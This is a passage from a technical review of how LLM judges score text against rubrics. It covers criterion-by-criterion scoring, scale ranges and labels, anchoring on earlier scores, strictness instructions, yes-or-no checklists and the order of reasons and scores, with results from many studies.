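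Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably detect non-factual content. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the six statements was about whether the explanation was true. The factual explanations were also only about one sentence long, which may have lowered their scores. Still, a false explanation can earn high scores for transparency or satisfaction when raters are not asked about accuracy.

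Agreement among the human raters was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from .04 to .11 across the groups of explanations. These values cover all six statements together, so they don't measure how well people agree on accuracy alone.

A separate accuracy score can still mix several qualities. *Judge Anything* (2025) uses a different 1-to-5 rubric for each quality, but groups accuracy with reliability and safety under "trustworthiness". An accurate answer with harmful content would raise the same question as the campfire answer.

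### Comprehensiveness

Noticing an omission requires some idea of what the answer should contain, which a checklist can provide. In *RubricRAG* (2026), which grades medical answers, the judge decides whether the answer satisfies each criterion, one at a time.

Without a checklist, a judge may go by length instead. In the film study, word count had a rank correlation of .51 with the judges' ratings and .46 with the human ratings. Both groups also rated harder texts higher. Some correlation with length is reasonable, because a fuller answer usually needs more words. The human correlation is a useful baseline, and the judges' preference for length was only slightly stronger. But if people also overvalue length, comparing the judges with them won't reveal the error.

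Asking the judge to reason more does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between an action plan's length and its score for level of detail. The correlation was stronger with three prompts that used longer reasoning than with direct scoring. Scoring from notes weakened it by only about 6%.

Counting ideas is easier than judging their depth, which fits the table above. Direct scoring reached .71 for the number of distinct solutions and .32 for their elaboration. The two experts' overall reliability of .84 again has no breakdown by criterion.

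### Creativity

People can disagree widely about creativity. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues on unusual uses for everyday objects, in which human raters had an average rank correlation of only .39 with one another across four criteria. The judge's correlation with the human raters was slightly higher, at .49. In the new study, experts reached .84, which shows that much higher agreement is possible with detailed rubrics, even on tasks designed to test creativity. However, the paper describes the experts' scores as "calibrated", so they may have agreed on standards before scoring.

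Tutone and colleagues compared human ratings of 200 short stories with ratings from an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B. Half the stories came from an online writing forum and half from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 human raters scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5 and submitted 441 sets of ratings, about two per story. The judge rated the same qualities.

| Overall creativity | Human average | Judge average |
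| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories by people | 3.16 | 4.90 |
| Stories by models | 3.27 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every model-written story a 5 for creativity, so its scores didn't show which stories were better. On the human-written stories, its rank correlation with people was .23 for creativity, .31 for elaboration and .01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores. People's creativity ratings were more closely linked to novelty, originality and surprise. This suggests the judge treated rich detail as creativity.

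The paper describes the judge's preference for model-written stories as self-preference, although none of the five models belongs to the Llama family. A general preference for machine-written prose would explain this better. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the human scale ran from "Poor" to "Excellent", while the judge's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A story with one obviously creative idea might meet that definition without being excellent. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in translation, which may have blurred differences in style.

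In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 professionals compared 11,012 pairs of marketing ideas and chose one from each pair, without a rubric. The ideas came from 16 models and covered 100 brands. Based on these choices, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. The professionals may have disagreed with one another, or the ideas may have been about equally good; the win rate alone cannot separate these explanations.

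GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same pairs. Their rankings of the 16 models correlated with the professionals' ranking at .04 to .63, depending on the judge, the prompt and the type of idea.

The 1-to-5 scores in this benchmark come from a separate test with general tasks, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. The judges scored the number, variety, originality and elaboration of the ideas. The prompt included the instruction "If you are unsure about the evaluation, choose the lower rating". Bhat and colleagues did not compare scores with and without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

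Scoring each criterion separately did not prevent a ceiling. On the list-making tasks, GPT-4o gave all 16 models a 5 for the number of ideas every time. The rubric awards a 5 for nine or more ideas and the tasks ask for as many as possible, so these scores were probably deserved. Originality scores distinguished the models better, with averages from 2.95 to 4.35.

Across the four types of task, GPT-4o's originality scores correlated at .13 to .33 with the professionals' ranking of the models. These correlations measure whether models that seem original on general tasks also produce marketing ideas that professionals like. They don't measure how accurately GPT-4o scored originality, because the professionals never saw the responses it was scoring. With only 16 models, even the .33 correlation could be due to chance.

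In CreaEval, the method of Wang and colleagues, one model reads the solution step by step and writes notes for each criterion, carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. The judge then scores the notes against the rubric without seeing the solution. Average agreement with the experts was .64, compared with .24 for direct scoring. A smaller model trained on part of the human scores reached .47.

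Separating analysis from judging seems to matter. When one model did both, using a table to organise its reasoning, agreement was .21. Scoring the six steps one after another without separate notes gave .22. The notes must also be good. Agreement fell to .49 without the summaries of earlier steps, and to .01 when the first model wrote all its notes in a single pass. Some of those single-pass notes contained little more than "Yes" or "No".

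CreaEval also improved originality scores on two simpler tasks, from .27 to .74 for unusual uses of objects and from .25 to .62 for stories. On the six-step task, it used about three times as many tokens as direct scoring and took nearly six times as long. The judge also cannot correct omissions in the notes. If the notes present the campfire explanation as true, the judge is unlikely to flag it.

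### One call or one call per criterion

A judge can score all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls prevent the score for relevance from influencing the score for creativity, and in Sunkavalli's essay audit they roughly halved the halo effect. Tutone and colleagues first had their judge score all 11 qualities in one call and found that the scores were too closely correlated. They switched to one call per quality, which raised the number of calls from 600 to 6,600 for 200 stories scored three times.

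Separate calls did not make those scores accurate, since the averages were near 5. A single call can also work well if the judge receives well-organised evidence. In CreaEval, the judge gives all 20 scores in one response and still agrees with the experts far better than the direct judges do. Separate calls therefore mainly reduce the influence of one score on another, and they cannot supply knowledge the judge lacks or make a generous judge stricter.

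### Leniency among many rules

Criteria can affect one another even when the judge has to give a separate verdict on each. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton study from November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues gave six judges 500 chatbot conversations and 57 rules for chatbot behavior. The judges decided whether a response broke a rule, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" rather than giving a score from 1 to 5.

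Each judge assessed every rule both alone and as part of the full list. Violation rates differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. "Be creative" was among the rules with large shifts. The judges almost always found fewer violations with the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

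Liao and colleagues also found that the verdict on a whole list contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of the increase may come simply from having more rules. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of separate calls, the chance of at least one false alarm among 57 rules would be 1 − 0.98^57, or about 68%. This doesn't affect the shifts for individual rules, but those shifts don't show which verdict is right, because there were no correct answers to compare with. A judge may overlook violations in a long list, or be too strict when it sees a rule alone.

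Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced the contradictions for three judges but increased them for two. Rewriting the rules worked better for Gemma 4 31B, the only judge tested this way. The two best rewritten lists stated which rules take priority and which have exceptions. They removed the contradiction in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced a contradiction in 4%.

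The same leniency might raise scores on a four-criterion rubric, but this is untested. Any effect might be modest, because four criteria are far closer to two rules than to 57. The rewritten lists suggest fixing the campfire problem by writing the priority into the rubric, for example by stating that an answer with a false central claim gets at most a 2.

### Combining four scores

Separate scores still leave the question of weights if the user needs a total. Suppose a judge scores the campfire answer and a plain but correct explanation of the seasons:

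| | Campfire answer | Plain, correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4 | 4 |
| Creativity | 5 | 2 |
| Unweighted average | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Average with accuracy counting for half | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Average, but no higher than accuracy | 1.00 | 3.75 |

The unweighted average lets four extra points for creativity and relevance make up for four lost on accuracy, which matters most to a child who wants to know why summers are warm. Giving accuracy more weight reduces how much the other scores can compensate, and capping the overall score of inaccurate answers prevents them from fully compensating. For advertising slogans, a user might reasonably give creativity the most weight instead.

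Scoring criteria on different scales can give them unequal weights without anyone noticing. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points. Creative content gets either 0 or 10 points, and organisation as a whole is worth 10, so one doubtful yes-or-no decision about creativity can change the total as much as the entire organisation score. Putting every criterion on a five-point scale would avoid this, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found five levels too fine for some criteria, even for human experts.

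Equal weights also have unequal effects when scores vary more on one criterion than on another. If every answer gets a 5 for relevance, relevance adds the same amount to every total and has no influence on the ranking. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which compares models on usefulness, expressiveness and novelty, corrects for this by standardising the scores before averaging them:

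z = (score − average for that criterion) / standard deviation for that criterion

Converting the scores to z-scores gives each criterion the same spread. But a model's z-score depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it cannot replace a fixed scale on which a 4 always means the same thing. Z-scores also magnify small, possibly accidental differences on a criterion where all the scores are close together.

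Another option is to learn the weights from human ratings. *SAJA* combines a judge's scores on several criteria using a small number of human labels. On SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries, its correlation with human ratings was .74, compared with .60 when it adjusted a single score. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* learns to combine judges that each use a different rubric, and LLM-Rubric, covered in the section on correcting scores, also learns from human ratings. Weights learned this way reflect what the raters rewarded, so accuracy will get too little weight if the raters overlook false claims.

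## What the number of points and the wording of each level do to the scores

The person who writes a rubric decides how many points the scale has, what to call them, what order to list them in, and what else to put in the prompt. Each of these choices can change a text's score, though ideally none would, since the text stays the same. The effect ranges from negligible to more than half a point on a five-point scale.

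### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) is the most direct comparison of scales against human ratings. It used 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rated all 150 items on each scale. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

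The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare each item's average human and judge scores. The ICC is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it drops when one set is consistently higher than the other, so the judge with inflated scores in the first section has an ICC of only .72.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
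| All 150 | .853 | .805 | .840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | .862 | .832 | .834 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | .565 | .404 | .476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | .517 | .570 | .470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale did best on STS-B, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench but worst on every other benchmark. MT-Bench is the closest of the six to general rubric grading, so its result makes it harder to apply the overall finding to chatbot answers. But with 25 items per benchmark, either exception could be due to chance, and so could the 0–5 scale's overall lead of .013 over 0–100. ICCs varied far more with the task than with the scale, and were near .9 for sentence similarity and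 near .5 for chatbot answers.

The weak result on 0–10 may be partly due to the human raters, because they switched scales too. Agreement among the six men fell from .904 on 0–5 to .836 on 0–10, and the judges' agreement with the men fell from .839 to .751. The six women agreed with one another equally well on both scales, and the judges' agreement with the women fell only from .831 to .805.

All this is indirect evidence about scales that use whole numbers from 1 to 5. The three scales started at 0 and allowed fractions, so 0–5 with one decimal place has 51 possible scores. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode and told the judges not to explain their scores.

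They also checked how well each judge's scores agreed across the three scales. The average ICC was .958 on moral decisions but .740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was just .479. Some of that disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of each token.

### Odd ranges and favourite numbers

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 scoring ranges, including unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers on each range, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Switching from 0–5 to the other 12 ranges moved 14.2% of the scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores changed more on tasks that call for judgment. For answers to prompts with detailed instructions, 26.0% of the scores moved by more than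 10 points, compared with 7.3% for a set of maths problems. The experiment didn't include human ratings, so it can't show which range is most accurate.

The worst range in the study was 6.2 to 7.2, which moved 81.5% of the scores by more than 10 points, probably because the judge gave excellent answers a round 7, only 80% of the way up that scale. The same explanation fits the range 1.3 to 2.04, where 2.0 is 95% of the way up and only 12.1% of the scores moved that far. Telling the judge when to give the maximum score reduced the instability. This also matters for ordinary scales, because a rubric like Google's sample, which lists the same qualities under 4 and 5, leaves unclear when an answer has earned the top score.

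Some of the changes in scores may have nothing to do with the scale. Using the range 0.74 to 1.48 changed 28.8% of the scores on a set of difficult chatbot prompts in one experiment, but only 13.8% in another.

Older judges also used certain numbers far more than others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score news summaries from 1 to 100. The models gave mostly scores between 70 and 100, used 90 and 95 far more often than neighbours such as 92, and hardly used anything from 1 to 60. In practice, the scale therefore had far fewer than 100 points. Both models are now outdated, but the finding is consistent with the newer evidence on number preferences in the section on how judges spread their scores.

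The same study measured how well GPT-4's scores ranked the summaries, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation:

| Scale | One answer | Average of ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | .339 | .397 |
| 1–10 | .428 | .389 |
| 1–100 | .383 | .379 |

With single answers, 1–5 did worst and 1–10 best, the reverse of the overall result from 2026. Both results can be right, because five whole numbers produce many ties, which hurt a ranking, while the ICC measures whether the scores are too high or too low. Averaging ten answers breaks most ties, and the three scales then perform about equally. In another test, GPT-4 was allowed to give scores such as 3.33 and 3.67 on the five-point scale. That raised τ to .413 without averaging, so much of the disadvantage of 1–5 seems to come from using only whole numbers.

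A scale with fewer points can make agreement with human ratings look better than it is. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 300 written explanations with those of trained assistants. Agreement was better with two or three categories than with seven points. For explanations of hateful posts, the two-category scores for informativeness reached an F1 of .97, where 1 is perfect. But a simple baseline scored only .01 lower, because nearly all of the explanations belonged in the same category.

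### The order and labels of the levels

A rubric usually lists its levels from 1 to 5 and labels them with digits. Li, Dou and colleagues also tried listing them from 5 to 1 or in random order, and replacing the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with human scores on the FLASK chatbot answers.

| Judge | Usual rubric | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
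| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | .553 | .575 | .559 | .556 | .554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .516 | .518 | .500 | .531 | .507 |
| Qwen3-32B | .532 | .535 | .512 | .539 | .526 |
| Qwen3-8B | .504 | .489 | .478 | .487 | .461 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | .495 | .492 | .476 | .488 | .496 |

The paper's results don't support its recommendation of unconventional formats, such as descending order or letters, as general advice. Most changes are smaller than .03 and reported without uncertainty ranges, and their direction depends on the judge. Random order lowered the correlation for four of the five judges but raised it for GPT-4o. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, did best with the usual rubric and lost the most with Roman numerals. The format had little effect on the overall distribution of scores, except for Qwen3-8B.

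Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also found mixed effects with *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric grading that shuffles the answer options by default. Turning the shuffling off changed exact agreement with the reference labels by −0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, −4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano and +4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each setting only once, so some of this is noise.

Some of the level descriptions may be unnecessary. In an experiment covered in the next section, describing only levels 1 and 5 did about as well as describing all five.

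### A score attached to a reference answer

Reference answers had a larger and more regular effect than order or labels. The reference answers in FLASK deserve a 5, so Li, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write others to match the descriptions of levels 1 to 4. When the prompt included one reference answer and its score, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that score. For example, a reference answer with a score of 2 led to more 2s.

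Giving the judge a reference answer scored 5 produced the highest correlation with human scores and made DeepSeek-V3 give fewer 5s. This suggests that the judge's scores had been too high partly because it lacked an example of excellent work. However, the reference answers scored 5 came from the original dataset, while models wrote the others, so the advantage may come from better answers as well as from the score attached to them.

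### An earlier score in the prompt

Many systems have a judge grade a draft, send it back for revision and grade it again, often with the old score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how an earlier score affects the new one on a scale from 0 to 5. They told the judge that each of 20 texts of moderate to good quality was a revision, and gave it an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

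| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share scoring at least 4 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than chance would explain for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the drop was large enough to fail more than a fifth of the texts that would otherwise have been judged on their merits.

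Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, and this experiment only partly fits that description. On one story, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no information about earlier attempts, 4.80 when the prompt only called the story a revision, and 4.36 when it gave an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The probability of a 5 dropped from .93 to almost zero, and nearly all of it moved to 4. On a summary, however, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. A low earlier score may therefore act partly as an anchor and partly as a sign that the text has already failed once. No earlier score was above 3.99, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise the new score.

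On the summary, neither warning the judge to disregard earlier scores nor making it analyse each criterion first reduced the drop in scores. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 with the analysis. The warning helped when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories. Without it, seeing a wrong earlier label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong label. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the task.

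A judge's score on one criterion can also influence its other scores in the same response. Stureborg and colleagues found that when GPT-4 scored summaries on several criteria at once, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of .979, compared with .315 for the human scores. This is another reason to use the separate calls described in the previous section.

### Graded examples

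Graded examples in the prompt give the judge something to compare with, and in the clock-drawing study they helped GPT-5 considerably with top scores. The gains elsewhere are modest. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark college chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. Five graded examples raised its accuracy on 819 decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong.

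On a set of chatbot conversations with mixed criteria, removing three graded examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing relevant examples may matter more than whether the prompt includes any. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed better with people when the prompt contained examples similar to the text being scored, though that judge dates from 2023.

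### Telling the judge to be strict

Users who get too many 4s and 5s often tell the judge to be harsher. Overton describes doing this in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post. GPT-OSS-120B rated short explanations by four models on nine qualities, each with five levels, and nearly everything scored above 4. Overton then added "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" and two similar reminders to the prompt. Average coherence fell from 4.86 to 3.63 for one model's explanations and by 0.39 to 0.53 for the other three. The scores also spread out more, but average relevance stayed at 5.00 or 4.99 for all four models.

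Without human ratings, Overton could not tell whether the lower and more varied scores were more accurate. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human ratings. Six fairly small judges from the GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, once with the ordinary prompt and once in the role of a strict judge. The table reports root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

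| Texts and prompt | Human average | Judge average | Error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays, ordinary | 3.486 | 3.345 | 0.644 | .504 |
| Essays, strict | 3.486 | 2.733 | 0.973 | .499 |
| Summaries, ordinary | 4.285 | 3.935 | 0.682 | .458 |
| Summaries, strict | 4.285 | 3.672 | 0.884 | .447 |

The strict role made the scores less accurate and the ranking no better. Most of the added error came from the shift in the average score. Subtracting the square of the mean difference from the squared error shows roughly how much error would remain if the averages matched. For the essays, this remainder is about 0.63 with the ordinary prompt and 0.62 with the strict one. For the summaries, it is 0.59 and 0.64. The strict role might have had a larger effect on the summaries if their ordinary prompt had not already asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator".

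The judges in this study were already too harsh, like most of those in Sunkavalli's essay audit. An instruction to be strict could help a lenient judge, but only if it lowered scores by the right amount. A judge that scores 0.33 too high, as GPT-5 did on some work in the study by Morabito and colleagues, would end up 0.28 too low if the instruction lowered its scores as much as it did on the Korean essays.

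*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) describes the same principle for tone. Its judges scored search results from 0 to 3 under prompts that ranged from blunt to very polite. Tone changed how strictly they scored, and agreement with human labels rose when this moved their average score towards the human average and fell when it moved their average further away. A user therefore needs some human scores to know whether to ask for stricter or more lenient scoring.

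None of these studies tests whether telling a judge to use the full range helps, and there is reason to doubt that it would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an explicit range of 1 to 100 and still used less than half of it. Where most texts are good, as with the summaries that people rated 4.285 on average, a judge that followed the instruction by giving more 1s and 2s would become less accurate.

### Yes-or-no criteria instead of a scale

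A more radical remedy is to drop the five levels and ask a series of yes-or-no questions. In Autorubric, each criterion has a weight, and a negative weight marks a fault. With yes-or-no criteria, the score is the sum of the weights that apply divided by the sum of the positive weights, with anything below 0 counting as 0. For the two explanations of the seasons from the previous section, a rubric might look like this:

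| Criterion | Weight | Campfire answer | Plain, correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the seasons by the tilt of the axis | 3 | no | yes |
| Covers all four seasons | 1 | yes | yes |
| Uses an image that a child will remember | 1 | yes | no |
| Explains the seasons by distance from the sun | −2 | yes | no |
| Score | | 0 / 5 = 0 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |

The judge no longer has to decide how much accuracy is worth, because the author of the rubric has done so in advance.

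It is less clear whether judges answer yes-or-no questions more reliably. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. For factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, it matched the reference label 87% of the time. For four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge is much more likely to guess right with two options than with several, and factual accuracy may be easier to label than naturalness. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reading the result as a ranking of formats. A fair test would ask about the same quality in both formats.

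Judges also differ in severity when they answer yes or no instead of rating on a scale. In another test by the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, but Claude gave the reports from OpenAI's system 62% of the available weight, while Gemini gave them 77%.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses pass-or-fail judges to check its products' output for problems such as factual errors or shallow reasoning, and analysts review what the judges flag. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. Over six months the judges failed 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs, and a second model could not confirm 94% of those failures. After a vendor updated one judge's model, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped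 from 97% to 11% in a day, although the outputs had not become less accurate.

The team chose a model for each judge separately and, for many judges, required up to five runs to agree before raising a flag. They also softened most of the rubrics, so that a judge should fail an output only for a clear violation, or only if the fault dominated the whole response. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judge for shallow reasoning went from failing 54.7% of the cases to failing 0.12%. All 21 judges still caught every severe failure that the team had written as a check.

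Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure the three changes separately, so it is unknown how much the softer rubrics contributed. They also tuned the judges on the same cases they report, and the severe failures were deliberately obvious, so the judges may now miss subtler ones.

Many of the rubrics had contained checklists of yes-or-no criteria in which any single item could fail the output, so each item added another chance of a false alarm. The team told 11 of the 21 judges to consider the response as a whole instead. Autorubric's weighted sum is less vulnerable to this problem because one wrong answer among ten equally weighted criteria changes the score by only a tenth. Five further judges, which had to check outputs against long lists of instructions, never became reliable enough to use. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, and the team now recommends a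 separate judge for each of the most important instructions.

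## Asking for reasons before the score

Many prompts have the judge explain itself before it gives a score. The judge prompts in *Amazon Nova Premier*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, have the judge write an explanation and then choose one of several levels. Logical coherence has five levels, from "Not at all" to "Yes", which a program converts to scores from 0 to 4. Recent models are also prompted this way. *CALM* (October 2026), a study of how to shorten language models' reasoning, had Qwen3.5-397B write one sentence of rationale before giving four scores from 10 to 100.

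Writing reasons first can change a score without making it more accurate. If people give an essay a 3, and a judge gives it a 4 when it scores first but a 2 when it writes reasons first, the score is off by one point either way. Most experiments on prompt order report only correlations, which stay the same when every score rises or falls by the same amount. These experiments show whether reasons help a judge rank texts, but they provide little evidence about whether its scores are too high or too low.

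### Shifts in the average score

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, measured the shift directly. They grouped dialogues written by a language model into 25 sets of four to six, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between two dialogues. Four OpenAI models rated every set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The prompt either described the output format or gave an example of it.

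| Judge | Output format | Score only | Score first | Reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | described | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | described | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | described | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

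With reasons first, the average score from the June version of GPT-4 rose from 3.26 to 5.34, where higher scores are harsher. That increase is 23% of the range, or about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Both versions of GPT-3.5 also became harsher, but scores from the November preview of GPT-4 fell slightly in both formats. The preview was already much harsher than the other models, so its scores had less room to rise, but this experiment isn't enough to tell whether that is the reason.

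The June version of GPT-4 gave similar reasons whether it wrote them before or after the score, but only in the reasons-first order were the problems already listed when it chose the number. The prompt also contained special rules, which told the judge to put the number of issues above their impact and to give extra weight to the worst aspects. A rule about the number of issues is easier to apply once the judge has listed them. When the researchers removed the special rules and rescored one of the sets, most scores fell and the order mattered less, which fits this explanation.

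The wording of the request may also have contributed. In the described format, the prompt told the judge to "point out the issues" in its reasons, which invites a list of faults and perhaps a harsher score. But the example format asked only for the reasons for the rating, and with that format GPT-3.5's scores rose by more than two points.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama collected no human scores because they considered the task too subjective. The dialogues were known to have problems, so the harsher scores may well have been better, but a set with one repeated sentence might deserve a 3.

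In an earlier experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 score 1,000 short machine-written storylines from 0 to 100 (*Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*). The scores were also lower, and closer together, when it wrote reasons first. Its written evaluations were mostly negative and similar to one another, and the researchers think the scores then depended more on these evaluations than on the storylines.

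The rank correlation with human scores fell from .499 to .472 when the judge gave reasons first, but this drop may come entirely from a difference in sampling. The score-only judge always picked the most likely token, while the reason-first score was the average of five random samples. In the same paper, the score-only prompt with random sampling had a rank correlation of .476, almost the same as the reason-first prompt. On the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the reason-first prompt did better than the sampled score-only prompt, at .508 against .490. The lower scores are therefore a firmer finding than the loss of agreement.

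In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that restructuring a judge's prompt, such as by reordering rubric items or changing how the prompt frames the task, effectively creates a new measuring instrument that needs its own consistency check. Moving the reasons before the score is the same kind of change, so scores from before and after the move don't belong in the same time series.

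### The puzzle of reasons that come too late

Chiang and Lee compared the orders against human ratings. They had GPT-3.5 rate the news summaries in SummEval, which people had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and averaged 20 sampled ratings per summary. Besides the three usual prompts, they tried one that asked how coherent (or fluent, and so on) the summary was, without restricting the form of the answer. The table gives the correlation between each prompt's ratings and the human ratings.

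| Quality | Score only | Free answer | Score first | Reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | .344 | .460 | .557 | .635 |
| Consistency with the article | .328 | .476 | .473 | .537 |
| Fluency | .361 | .477 | .451 | .479 |
| Relevance | .353 | .324 | .509 | .444 |
| Average | .347 | .434 | .498 | .524 |

Both prompts that asked for reasons did better than the score-only prompt on every quality. Most of the gain came from asking for reasons at all, in either order. The average rose by .151 when the prompt asked for reasons after the score, and by another .026 when it asked for them before the score. Relevance, however, was lower when the reasons came first.

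This is puzzling, because reasons written after the score cannot influence it. Chiang and Lee suspect that asking the model to explain its rating pushes it towards ratings that are easy to explain, and that a rating close to the human one is easier to explain than one far from it.

Their own results suggest that the conjecture can't fully explain the improvement. The free-answer prompt included no request for an explanation, and GPT-3.5 mostly replied with just a number, as it did under the score-only prompt. Yet the correlation for coherence rose from .344 to .460, and for consistency and fluency the free-answer prompt did as well as the score-first prompt. The wording of the score-only prompt, which ended with the quality's name and the words "score only", seems to have hurt the ratings. Adding evaluation steps to that prompt also raised its correlation for coherence, to .450, without any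 explanation from the judge. A fairer test of the conjecture would compare the free-answer prompt with the same prompt plus a request for reasons after the score.

The score-only prompt was fragile in other ways. When it included evaluation steps, its correlations dropped sharply at a lower temperature and when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to act as a human annotator. Correlations for the two prompts that asked for reasons changed little in either test, so some of those prompts' advantage may be stability.

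The advantage of asking for reasons first was slightly clearer on a second dataset, of chatbot replies. The reasons-first prompt had a higher correlation with human ratings than the score-first prompt on all four qualities, with the largest gap on whether the reply used the facts supplied (.725 against .580). The paper also lists a rank correlation for each quality, but the values for the two orders are identical to three decimal places on all four, which is probably a copying error. Chiang and Lee conclude that neither order is significantly better, and recommend asking for reasons either before or after the score.

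### When a good rubric makes reasons unnecessary

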